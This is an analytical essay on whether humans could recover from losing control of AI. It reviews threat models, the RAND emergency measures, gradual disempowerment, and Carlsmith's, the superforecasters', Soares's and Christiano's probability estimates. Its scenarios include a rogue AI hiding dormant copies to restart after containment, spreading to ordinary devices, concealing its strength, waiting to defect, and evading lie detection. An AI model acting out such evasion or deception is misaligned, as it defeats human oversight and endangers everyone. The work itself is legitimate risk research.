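Gruetzemacher's adversarial cases differ from his accidental ones in that the AI resists attempts to regain control. An accidental case may end as soon as someone cuts the connection between the AI systems, because none of them will try to restore it. In an adversarial case, the AI adapts to whatever the responders do. It could set dormant copies to restart when the news suggests that the emergency is over.

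Gruetzemacher warns that responders who lift containment before they have eliminated the AI will have to start over. Replacing the affected computers and networks would almost certainly eliminate it, but he doubts any society would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

Accidental losses of control are not always easy to reverse, since they include people slowly losing skills as they come to depend on AI. Hospitals that depend on an AI system in this way would stop working if someone disconnected it, even if the system did not resist.

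Whether an AI system would resist at all depends on its goals and what it could achieve. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that such a system must be able to plan, and must care about results far enough ahead to use the power it gains. It must also prefer going rogue to its best alternative. That preference depends on its chance of success, how much it values the power, how much it objects to the means, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved. A system with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to take over the world, would hardly need to consider failure.

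On this account, being able to regain control can make losing it less likely, because an AI that expects people to regain control has less to gain from seizing power. Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about deterrence but allows that a system that knows it will soon be replaced might take the risk anyway. Deterrence is also irrelevant to accidental losses, where no system is weighing its chances.

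### How far the systems have spread and what they need

Every AI system runs on physical machines, which gives people some leverage over it. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Fewer might be enough for it to survive in one region. People still do most of the building, supplying and repairing of this infrastructure, and they could in principle stop. A system that could maintain itself with robots would no longer be vulnerable in this way.

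People can use their leverage over an AI system only if they know where to apply it. They can cut the power to a single data centre, but once a system has copied itself to millions of ordinary devices, any measure broad enough to reach it also affects everyone else. A swarm of fairly simple self-copying agents could therefore be harder to eradicate than a much more capable system confined to one building.

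### Emergency measures with global reach

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings shield equipment somewhat, and large computing facilities may shield it well. The pulse could cripple the power and communications that people need to survive and fight back, while leaving well-shielded machines running. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack on them and retaliate.

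Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would still disrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential services. It would also be very hard, because the internet has few central points of failure, many of its operators are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

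Governments could also release specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue system for computing power, or to hunt it down. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative. A program restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to win. But it could use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal its computing power.

Vermeer studied an especially hard case, in which the AI had already spread worldwide or was about to, and left out both local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the system. The study therefore gives little reason to think that most losses of control would be irrecoverable. It does undermine the hope that humanity could always fall back on a drastic last resort, since the most drastic measures might do more harm to people than to the AI.

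### Whether states can act together

Vermeer considered only measures that needed no lengthy negotiation with other countries. He argues that if governments planned before a crisis, they could respond quickly at local, regional and national levels instead of relying on one destructive global measure. Gruetzemacher thinks no country could manage a major incident involving widely distributed systems without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

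Governments might not agree on what they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times by RAND, in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if an AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far.

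That pessimism is weak evidence, because the designers of the exercise decided how far the agents had spread. The problem of attribution seems more likely to recur in a real crisis. A government that suspects a rival of the attack is very unlikely to let the rival's engineers into its networks, even if the same system has attacked both countries.

### When people slowly lose influence

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI system has to rebel. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. That dependence disappears as AI replaces the work. For example, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. It could also use AI to influence culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people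 to organise against it.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this disempowerment would be "global and permanent", and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. It might be permanent because people usually win back lost influence by using the influence they still have. They strike, vote or take their money elsewhere, which works only while someone needs their labour, support or business. If losing influence in one area also weakens people's position in the others, the loss becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, a process known as entrenchment.

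Lost skills could make a loss of control harder to reverse in a similar way. In the mathematical model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), human ability sustains itself above a certain threshold and keeps declining below it. If people rely on AI long enough to fall below the threshold, removing the AI does not restore the ability, and they have to rebuild it, for instance through apprenticeships and protected practice. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people can relearn a skill they have lost completely, but so slowly that getting halfway takes about 2,000 of the model's time units, even with all AI removed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds an economic obstacle. Beyond a "reversibility threshold", rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that institutions would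 have good reason to keep using AI.

These results come from assumptions about how skills and institutions behave, and nobody has measured where the thresholds are. But they describe how people could regain control of an AI system by switching it off and still be unable to do what it did for them, such as running their food supply or their courts.

The mechanism does not show that a loss of control is permanent, because recovery can become harder without becoming impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet that condition, since people may keep the right to overrule it, the option of replacing it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

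Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out resistance and include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. Jedlička points out that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites, who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because institutions in the United States, the European Union and China differ so much that AI will spread at different speeds and in different ways.

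This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline. If even one large country kept control, it would preserve skills and institutions that others could use to recover. The objection is less convincing against irreversibility. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and he also describes forces that would favour entrenchment, such as technological lock-in and a political bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the systems. Resistance would probably work best early, while employers and governments still needed the people resisting.

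### What preparation changes

Gruetzemacher's argument that resilience can move a case from "impossible" to "extremely costly" relies on limits that an AI cannot overcome by being clever. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligent system would be subject to physics, information theory and the limits of computation. For example, if a power station has a manual switch that no software can bypass, a person standing next to it can turn the station off. To prevent this, an AI would have to stop or persuade that person, which is much less certain to work than exploiting a software flaw. Gruetzemacher wants experts to list all such conditions that recovery depends on, so that engineers and governments can make sure they hold.

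Another kind of preparation limits the harm done by the response. Reserves of food and medicine let more people survive a shutdown, so leaders are more likely to order one in time. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that fallback systems make switching AI off less disruptive. According to Gruetzemacher, researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no state has acted on their findings.

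The case for switches and stockpiles is fairly strong, because they would also help in ordinary disasters. It is less clear that preparation could restore control in the worst cases. Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems considered secure today would also withstand a superintelligence, and he admits that many of the measures may achieve little unless most countries adopt them. The measures must also remain usable as dependence on AI grows, because a manual switch is of little use if so much relies on the power station that nobody dares to turn it off.

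Because recovery depends on preparation, the same AI behaviour may count as a loss of control in one society but not in another. Suppose identical AI systems run the power grids of two countries, and one night both stop accepting commands. In one country, engineers disconnect the AI, run the grid by hand as they practise every year, and restore power by morning. In the other, the last engineers who knew how to do this have retired. Restoring power takes five months, and thousands of people die.

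Under the 2026 safety report's definition, only the second country lost control, because regaining it was extremely costly only there. The EU's Code would treat both countries alike if losing the ability to direct a system is enough to count as a loss of control. The narrower definition is a poor way to track how AI systems behave, because if every country trained its engineers, the number of losses of control could fall even while the systems followed instructions less reliably.

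### A simple model of recovery

A small model can illustrate when a loss of control becomes permanent. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of any real risk.

Suppose that the chance of recovery never changes and that losses of control have a half-life of ten years. People reverse half of them in the first ten years, half of the remainder in the next ten, and so on. The share still unreversed after *t* years is

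2^(−*t*/10).

With entrenchment, the yearly recovery rate starts at 0.07, almost the same as before, but declines as e^(−0.1*t*), halving about every seven years. Over all future time, the rate adds up to only 0.07 ÷ 0.1 = 0.7. People therefore never reverse about half of the losses of control (e^(−0.7) ≈ 0.5).

| Years since the loss | Still lost, constant chance | Still lost, declining chance |
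|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 94% |
| 10 | 50% | 64% |
| 50 | 3% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 50% |

If the chance of regaining control stays constant, some losses last for generations, but none is permanent. If the chance declines over time, about 70% of the recoveries that will ever happen come in the first ten years, and almost none come after fifty. The two cases look nearly the same after one year, so people living through the early stages could not tell from the number of recoveries so far whether the remaining losses would ever end.

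Preparation can help by raising the initial recovery rate or by slowing entrenchment. Doubling the initial recovery rate to 0.14 reduces the share of losses that are never reversed from about 50% to 25%. Halving the speed of entrenchment has the same effect, because the final share depends only on the ratio of the initial recovery rate to the speed of entrenchment. A country that cannot improve its emergency response could therefore do as much good by keeping its engineers in practice, if that slowed entrenchment enough.

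The result is very sensitive to the recovery rate in the distant future. If the rate stopped falling when it reached 0.001 a year, people would eventually reverse every loss, although each halving of the number that remained would take about 700 years. Nobody could measure such a small rate in advance, so a forecast that a loss will be permanent, rather than extremely long, depends heavily on assumptions. The rate might also rise, for instance if researchers learned more about the system's weaknesses.

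Extinction makes a loss permanent even without entrenchment. If the recovery rate stayed at 0.07 a year but humanity also faced an extinction rate of 0.01 a year while control was lost, one loss in eight would end in extinction.

A loss of control could also be irreversible from its first day, if the AI system had already entrenched itself before anyone noticed. As long as people survive and their chance of regaining control does not dwindle towards zero, they will eventually regain it, so a permanent loss requires either entrenchment or extinction.

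## How the criterion changes estimates of likelihood

A forecast that humans will irrecoverably lose control of AI combines a judgement about whether they will lose control with one about whether they will ever get it back. Many published estimates give a single figure for both. Two forecasters with very different numbers may therefore disagree about either judgement, or only about what "loss of control" means.

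### One risk and its two factors

Let *L* be the event that humans lose control of AI at least once in some period, such as this century. Then

P(irrecoverable loss) = P(*L*) × P(humans never regain control | *L*),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the chance of losing control is 30%, and the chance that people then never regain it is 10%, the chance of an irrecoverable loss is 3%. Someone with a broad definition would put the risk of "loss of control" at 30%, and someone who requires permanence would put it at 3%.

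The ratio of the broad figure to the narrow one depends only on the second factor, the chance of never recovering. If that chance is 10%, the broad figure is ten times the narrow one, and if it is 90%, about 1.1 times. The choice of definition therefore makes more difference to the estimates of people who are more optimistic about recovery.

Changing the definition of *L* changes both factors but not their product, as long as the definition covers every irrecoverable loss. Suppose most of the 30% consists of episodes that engineers would end within hours, and the chance of a loss that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse is 6%. Under the wording of the 2026 safety report, the first factor falls to 6%, the second rises to 50%, and the product is still 3%. The same forecast can therefore give a 90% or a 50% chance of recovery, depending on the definition, so a forecaster who gives a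 chance of recovery needs to say what people would be recovering from.

### Repeated episodes

Humans could lose control more than once. Suppose losses of control happen at random, at an average rate of 0.1 a year, and each has a 2% chance of being irrecoverable, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss of control in *t* years is then 1 − e^(−0.1*t*). Irrecoverable losses happen at a rate of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, so the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.002*t*).

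| Years | At least one episode | An irrecoverable one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 2% |
| 25 | 92% | 5% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 18% |

A forecaster using the broad definition would call loss of control within 25 years almost certain, while one who requires permanence would call it unlikely. The broad estimate also soon stops being informative, because it barely changes between 50 and 100 years even though the irrecoverable risk nearly doubles. Anyone who prefers the broad definition would do better to forecast the number of episodes per decade than whether any will occur.

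Anyone who combines this model with the identity above could confuse two numbers, because the chance that "a loss of control would be permanent" could mean either. Each episode has a 2% chance of being irrecoverable, but given that at least one episode happens in 25 years, the chance that at least one is irrecoverable is about 5.3%. The second number is higher because there are 2.5 episodes on average in that period.

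### Why the episodes would not be independent

The model assumes that no episode affects the next, which is almost certainly false. People might learn from each episode how to reverse the next, but the systems involved in later episodes will probably be more capable. The table shows how much these effects could matter over five episodes if the first has a 2% chance of being irrecoverable.

| How the chance changes after each episode | At least one of five is irrecoverable |
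|---|---|
| It halves, as people learn | 3.8% |
| It stays at 2% | 9.6% |
| It doubles, as systems become more capable | 51% |

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects some pressures to help people correct AI failures and others to hinder them. A serious failure could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. Carlsmith finds it plausible that failures will grow more severe while people still manage to contain them. But a repair may fix only the problems people can see. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect.

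Carlsmith also argues that more capable systems will give fewer warnings, whether or not anyone has made them safer, because they will be better at not getting caught. This would make a simple count of incidents misleading. If the rate of episodes fell from 0.1 to 0.02 a year while the chance that each is irrecoverable rose from 2% to 20%, observers would see 80% fewer incidents even though the yearly risk of an irrecoverable loss had doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%.

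Losses of control might also come in clusters. In one of Carlsmith's scenarios, a system with bad goals behaves well for a long time after its release because open defiance isn't worth the risk. It stops behaving well once other systems have disrupted civilization enough to improve its chances. People would then face a second loss of control while still dealing with the first, and the two together could be much harder to reverse than either alone.

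Some researchers doubt that this kind of arithmetic suits the problem. Barrett and colleagues cite researchers who argue that classic probabilistic methods, designed for the failure of separate components, can't be applied to loss of control in complex systems. This is a good reason not to trust any particular rate, but a weaker objection to the identity, which holds for any probabilities a person assigns and is mainly useful for checking whether they are consistent. Stix and colleagues say more research is needed on which minor failures are likely to be warning shots for worse ones and how far anyone can extrapolate from them.

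### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is the most useful worked example because it breaks the risk into steps, one of which concerns correction. Carlsmith estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. These systems, which he calls APS systems, outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well how gaining power over humans would affect those plans.

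The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) to assess the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports the results. The superforecasters first worked alone and then challenged each other's views on a shared platform. The group's figure for each premise is the median of its members' final forecasts, from May 2023.

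Each premise is conditional on all the earlier ones.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
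| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Some of this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

In Carlsmith's fourth premise, "high-impact" means roughly that the systems together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. People might still stop such systems and regain control. The report's abstract describes the fifth premise as "the full disempowerment of humanity", but the premise requires the disempowerment to be permanent in both places where Carlsmith states it in full.

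Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises therefore gives something close to a broad estimate, and including the fifth gives a narrow one.

| Multiplied through | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact failure (premise 4) | 13.5% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Permanent disempowerment (premise 5) | 5.4% | 0.5% | 10 |
| Existential catastrophe (premise 6) | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

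Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the broad measure but differ tenfold on the narrow one. Almost all of that difference comes from the fifth premise, that AI systems which have already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity permanently. Carlsmith gives this a 40% probability, and the superforecasters give it 5%.

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the probability of a high-impact failure that does not end in permanent disempowerment, which is 8.1% for Carlsmith and 9.9% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters, who consider permanent disempowerment less likely than Carlsmith does, therefore consider a failure that stops short of it slightly more likely.

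However, the near-agreement on high-impact failures is partly a coincidence. The first three premises multiply to 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so they thought it about twice as likely as he did that people would build these systems and find it hard to make them safe. They then gave a much lower chance than Carlsmith did to the fourth premise, that the systems would do great damage. That judgement also involves correction, but at an earlier stage, because Carlsmith explains that the fourth premise could fail if people respond well to smaller warning shots.

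The last premise, which depends little on what AI systems will do, widens the gap by another factor of about 2.4. Carlsmith regards it as substantially a question of philosophy and ethics, since it concerns how much value the future would lose if humans no longer shaped it. Someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future could accept the first five premises and still reject this one.

### The superforecasters' overall figure

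The superforecasters gave a 1% probability that all six premises are true, about five times the product of their separate estimates for each premise. One possible reason is that the median of a group's overall estimates need not equal the product of its medians for each premise.

Adding permanence to a definition can also lower estimates through a bias that critics call the multi-stage fallacy. People who feel uncertain tend to give each step in a scenario a moderate probability, and multiplying many moderate probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 50% each give a combined probability of 1.6%. Requiring permanence adds another step about which forecasters can be uncertain. Carlsmith acknowledges the risk but points out that putting everything into one premise can hide how many things have to go wrong.

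In answer to a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. They gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by then, which implies a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by this path alone, more than ten times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying the premises. The later end date explains some of the difference, and the question did not limit the cause to systems that seek power. Even so, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the claim that superforecasters put the narrow risk at a fraction of a percent.

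Carlsmith's figures are no more certain. In his sensitivity tests, plausible low and high probabilities for the premises gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and he says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without saying which premises he had revised, so readers cannot tell whether he had come to expect more failures or less correction.

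### What high-impact failure leaves out

High-impact failure is only a proxy for loss of control in the broad sense, and it misses in several directions.

The estimates of 13.5% and 10.4% leave out episodes below the $1 trillion threshold. That threshold is about 700 times the one Stix and colleagues use for their middle degree, Bounded loss of control, so an AI that shut down a country's ports for a month could fall well short of it. The estimates also leave out passive loss of control and accidents in which no system seeks power. A full estimate of loss of control in the broad sense would therefore be higher than either figure.

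In another respect the proxy is too broad, because the damage is a total across all systems. A thousand separate $1 billion thefts by AI systems would reach the threshold even if people stopped every system involved within an hour. Under the 2026 safety report's definition, perhaps none of these thefts would count as a loss of control.

Some high-impact failures that fall short of permanent disempowerment are still never fully reversed. Carlsmith briefly considers cases in which people share power with a hostile system because they cannot remove it or are unwilling to do what removing it would require. Humanity would keep some power but never regain control of that system. The 8.1% and 9.9% above therefore include some losses that are permanent but partial.

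The fifth premise also combines two claims that should be separated when studying permanence: that AI systems disempower nearly everyone, and that they do so for good. If they ruled for forty years before people overthrew them, the premise would be false. Nobody in either exercise gave a separate probability for such a case. The 40% and the 5% are therefore not estimates of how likely people are to recover once fully disempowered, and that probability could be much higher or lower.

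Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. By then they could probably check whether AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, but not whether a disempowerment was permanent, since it might end in 2090. Superforecasters earn their reputation by answering questions that someone can eventually score, so there is less reason to defer to them about permanence than about high-impact failures.

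### When little lies between a serious failure and a fatal one

The broad and narrow definitions can give the same numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assigns probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% to Carlsmith's six premises. He chose these quickly and thought they were probably too low.

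| | High-impact failure | Permanent disempowerment | High-impact failure without permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 13.5% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.4% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| Soares | 73% | 69% | 4% |

Requiring loss of control to be permanent barely changes Soares's estimate of how likely it is. He is by far the most worried of the three, but he also gives the lowest chance of a great AI disaster that does not permanently disempower humanity.

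His reason is that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. He thinks a mind's abilities may jump sharply as the quality of its thinking slowly improves. For example, a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds could accomplish in the same time. If AI progressed like this, developers whose systems were too weak to do great harm could have unstoppable ones soon after, possibly within a weekend, with hardly anything happening in between.

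Soares adds that people would waste a warning if they got one. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning shot and predicts that governments still will not manage to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

Carlsmith disputes both points in his replies, which appear alongside the review. The first aircraft flew only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of gradual improvement. AI could also improve gradually, spending plenty of time in the range where it is dangerous but correctable. As for warnings, Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, until people stop it by turning off the whole internet and destroying a great many computers. He expects an extreme reaction, including research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing clusters.

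Soares concedes that this particular disaster might change people's minds, but he doesn't expect it to happen, because only an AI within a narrow range of ability would cause it. So the dispute about warnings is partly a dispute about how narrow that range is. Carlsmith was sympathetic to the idea that it is narrow and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 do little to settle this, because all of them did far less than a trillion dollars of damage. Soares's argument is compatible with any number of small failures. A very large failure that people then brought under control would count against it, but there has been none.

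The range in which a loss of control is harmful but still reversible can also be narrow for one kind of loss and wide for another. Soares describes a single system that becomes able to overpower everyone. A slow loss of control through dependence on AI might stay in that range for decades, so someone who accepts his argument about takeover could still arrive at very different overall estimates of likelihood under the broad and narrow definitions.

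### Takeover and an irreversibly worse future

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published estimates in 2023 that separate AI takeover from other ways the future could go wrong. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his estimates.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that this AI builds later |
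| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% additional extinction risk, 15% everything else |

"Powerful" here means powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise, and said he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days.

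The whole 22% for takeover is part of the 46% for permanent outcomes, so these figures count every takeover as irreversible. The table has no category for a takeover that people later overthrew. The 22% is therefore not the overall chance of losing control, which would include recoverable episodes and is not given anywhere.

The figures do separate irreversibility from loss of control. More than half of the irreversible outcomes, 24 of the 46 percentage points, involve no AI takeover. For example, people might ruin their future through a war fought with new weapons while their AI systems obeyed every order. Permanence alone therefore cannot identify loss of control, and it does not necessarily follow from loss of control either.

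The table also suggests that a takeover may not kill most people. The probability that most humans die because of a takeover is 11%, about half the total probability of takeover. In the other half, most people survive for at least the first ten years. A forecaster who counted only extinction as an irrecoverable loss would miss these cases, even though by Christiano's accounting humans never regain control.

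### Estimates since 2023

All of these estimates are several years old. In 2021, Carlsmith was unsure whether anyone would build capable AI agents by 2070, or have much reason to. By 2026, companies were already selling agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so anyone repeating the exercise would surely give the first two premises higher probabilities. Setting both to 100% raises Carlsmith's estimates to 26% for high-impact failure and 10% for permanent disempowerment, and the superforecasters' to 14.5% and 0.7%. The ratio between the broad and narrow estimates stays the same because it depends only on the fifth premise, and events since 2021 have provided much less evidence about that premise.

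Newer estimates that give both numbers are hard to find. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that insiders usually state their odds as "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or some other doomsday. A person's p(doom) does not show how likely that person thinks it is that people will lose control and then regain it. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) gives rough estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. These estimates would not include a case in which AI systems seized power and people overthrew them a decade later, because humanity would have survived.

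Other recent work on loss of control gives no numerical estimates. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates how well existing studies support the claim that models have properties linked to loss of control. It finds the support weak, and attributes this to immature evaluation methods rather than to low risk. Because the review examines properties of models, it bears mainly on whether people will lose control, and much less on whether society could regain it.

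*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the first safety report on how experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control over AI in the next several years. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. Both documents use a definition that allows very different views of how hard recovery must be. This could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it, since the experts also disagree about how quickly AI will advance.

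Forecasters who disagree about existential catastrophe can give closer estimates for a broader set of outcomes. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it examined why they disagreed. The groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For a broader set of severe harms, including extinction and outcomes such as very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters similarly converge on high-impact failure. But the project's second question covered the next 1,000 years instead of the rest of this century, so the longer period may explain the convergence better than the broader set of outcomes does.

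### Which disagreements are verbal

A disagreement about the likelihood of losing control over AI is verbal if it disappears once both people state what they are counting. The easiest way to check is to ask each of them for two probabilities, one for losing control in any form and one for never regaining it. If one person says 30% and the other 3%, but both would put any loss at 30% and permanent loss at 3%, they disagree only about whether "loss of control" includes temporary losses.

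A superforecaster who puts the risk of losing control of AI at about 10% and one who puts it at about 0.5% might hold the same view, if the first is estimating the chance of high-impact failures and the second the chance of permanent disempowerment. Journalists could still present them as an alarmist and a sceptic.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about more than definitions. They give similar chances of a high-impact failure by 2070, but differ eightfold on the chance that such a failure would grow into permanent disempowerment. A survey using the broad definition would cover only high-impact failures, so it would show near-agreement and hide this difference.

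Soares disagrees with the other two about more than whether people could correct a failure. He put the chance of a high-impact failure at five to seven times their estimates, mainly because he was much surer that people would build dangerous systems and fail to make them safe. If he were persuaded that people could usually reverse a takeover, his narrow estimate would fall but his broad one would stay at 73%.

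In a third kind of disagreement, two people both expect permanent disempowerment but differ over how bad it would be, as the 95% and 40% estimates for Carlsmith's last premise suggest. Evidence about recovery would not settle this, since both already assume there will be no recovery.

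## "Permanent disempowerment" and views on civilizational recovery

Some surveys of AI risk ask how likely humanity is to suffer "permanent disempowerment". The answers depend partly on whether respondents expect survivors of a collapse to rebuild civilization.

### Where the permanence clause comes from

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom expressed the permanence requirement by calling the gravest outcomes "terminal". The term covered more than death from the start. For a single person, a terminal outcome might also be permanent severe brain injury or a life sentence in prison. An existential risk is both terminal and global. The *Existential risk* reference page on the online forum LessWrong quotes his original wording for outcomes short of extinction, which "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

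In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which excludes new dark ages, however terrible. He sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future that gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. In an interview with Fitch, he gave an example of a world without civilization, in which a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild and humanity lives by foraging from then on.

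Ord formally defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition does not contain the word "permanent", but Greaves points out that Ord's discussion makes clear he means permanent destruction. Part of his reason is that such a catastrophe leaves no second chance. A collapse leaves no second chance only if the survivors never rebuild, so calling a collapse an existential catastrophe requires a forecast about the survivors, possibly over thousands of years.

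### Never reversed, or very unlikely to be

"Permanent" can mean that nobody ever reverses the loss, or that nobody is likely to. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), illustrate the difference with a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. It would be strange to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as any other. But if humanity did escape, its loss of potential would not have been permanent.

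Greaves puts the chance of escape at about 1% and uses the case to test what "potential" means. If humanity's potential is the best future that is still possible, the regime destroys none of it, because a free future remains possible. By the same definition, even extinction might destroy nothing, since physics allows an extremely small chance that a quantum fluctuation would bring everyone back.

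Both papers favour a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves suggests that "large" might mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

As a simplified example, suppose a free future is worth 1, extinction or endless dictatorship is worth 0, and, before the event, humanity was certain to have a free future. If the chance of recovery is *r*, the event removes a fraction 1 − *r* of the expected value, ignoring whatever people lose while they wait to recover.

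| Event | Chance of recovery | Expected value lost | Existential catastrophe at a 90% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship with a slight chance of escape | 1% | 99% | Yes |
| Collapse, as a pessimist about recovery sees it | 50% | 50% | No |
| Collapse, as an optimist about recovery sees it | 95% | 5% | No |

If "permanent" means "never reversed", nobody can classify a case until its final outcome is known. If it means "very unlikely to be reversed", the dictatorship qualifies from its first day, even if people later overthrow it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe such an escape as a second event, an "existential eucatastrophe", which greatly raises the expected value of the future. If the regime instead lasts and the remaining hope of escape disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes.

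The expected-value definition needs to specify which probabilities it uses. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably expects to be free within their lifetimes. Recovery is likely on most people's evidence, but its objective chance is almost zero. An AI system that hid the strength of its position could put people in the same situation. Greaves leans towards using evidence-based probabilities but allows that a reasonable person could prefer objective chances.

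An expected-value definition also does not require the harm to last. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss could be as great as that from extinction. Greaves suggests that writers might add a permanence condition to exclude such cases and focus on lasting dangers, which are the ones that worry people in practice. Adding the condition for this reason does not imply that short disasters matter less.

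*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* goes further and calls "unrecoverable" and "permanent" states a superfluous concept. This view has some merit, because once a forecaster has given a probability of recovery for each kind of disaster, the label "permanent" adds no information. But a survey that asks about permanent disempowerment collects only one number, and respondents have to decide for themselves how to account for possible recovery.

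### What AI researchers answered in 2023

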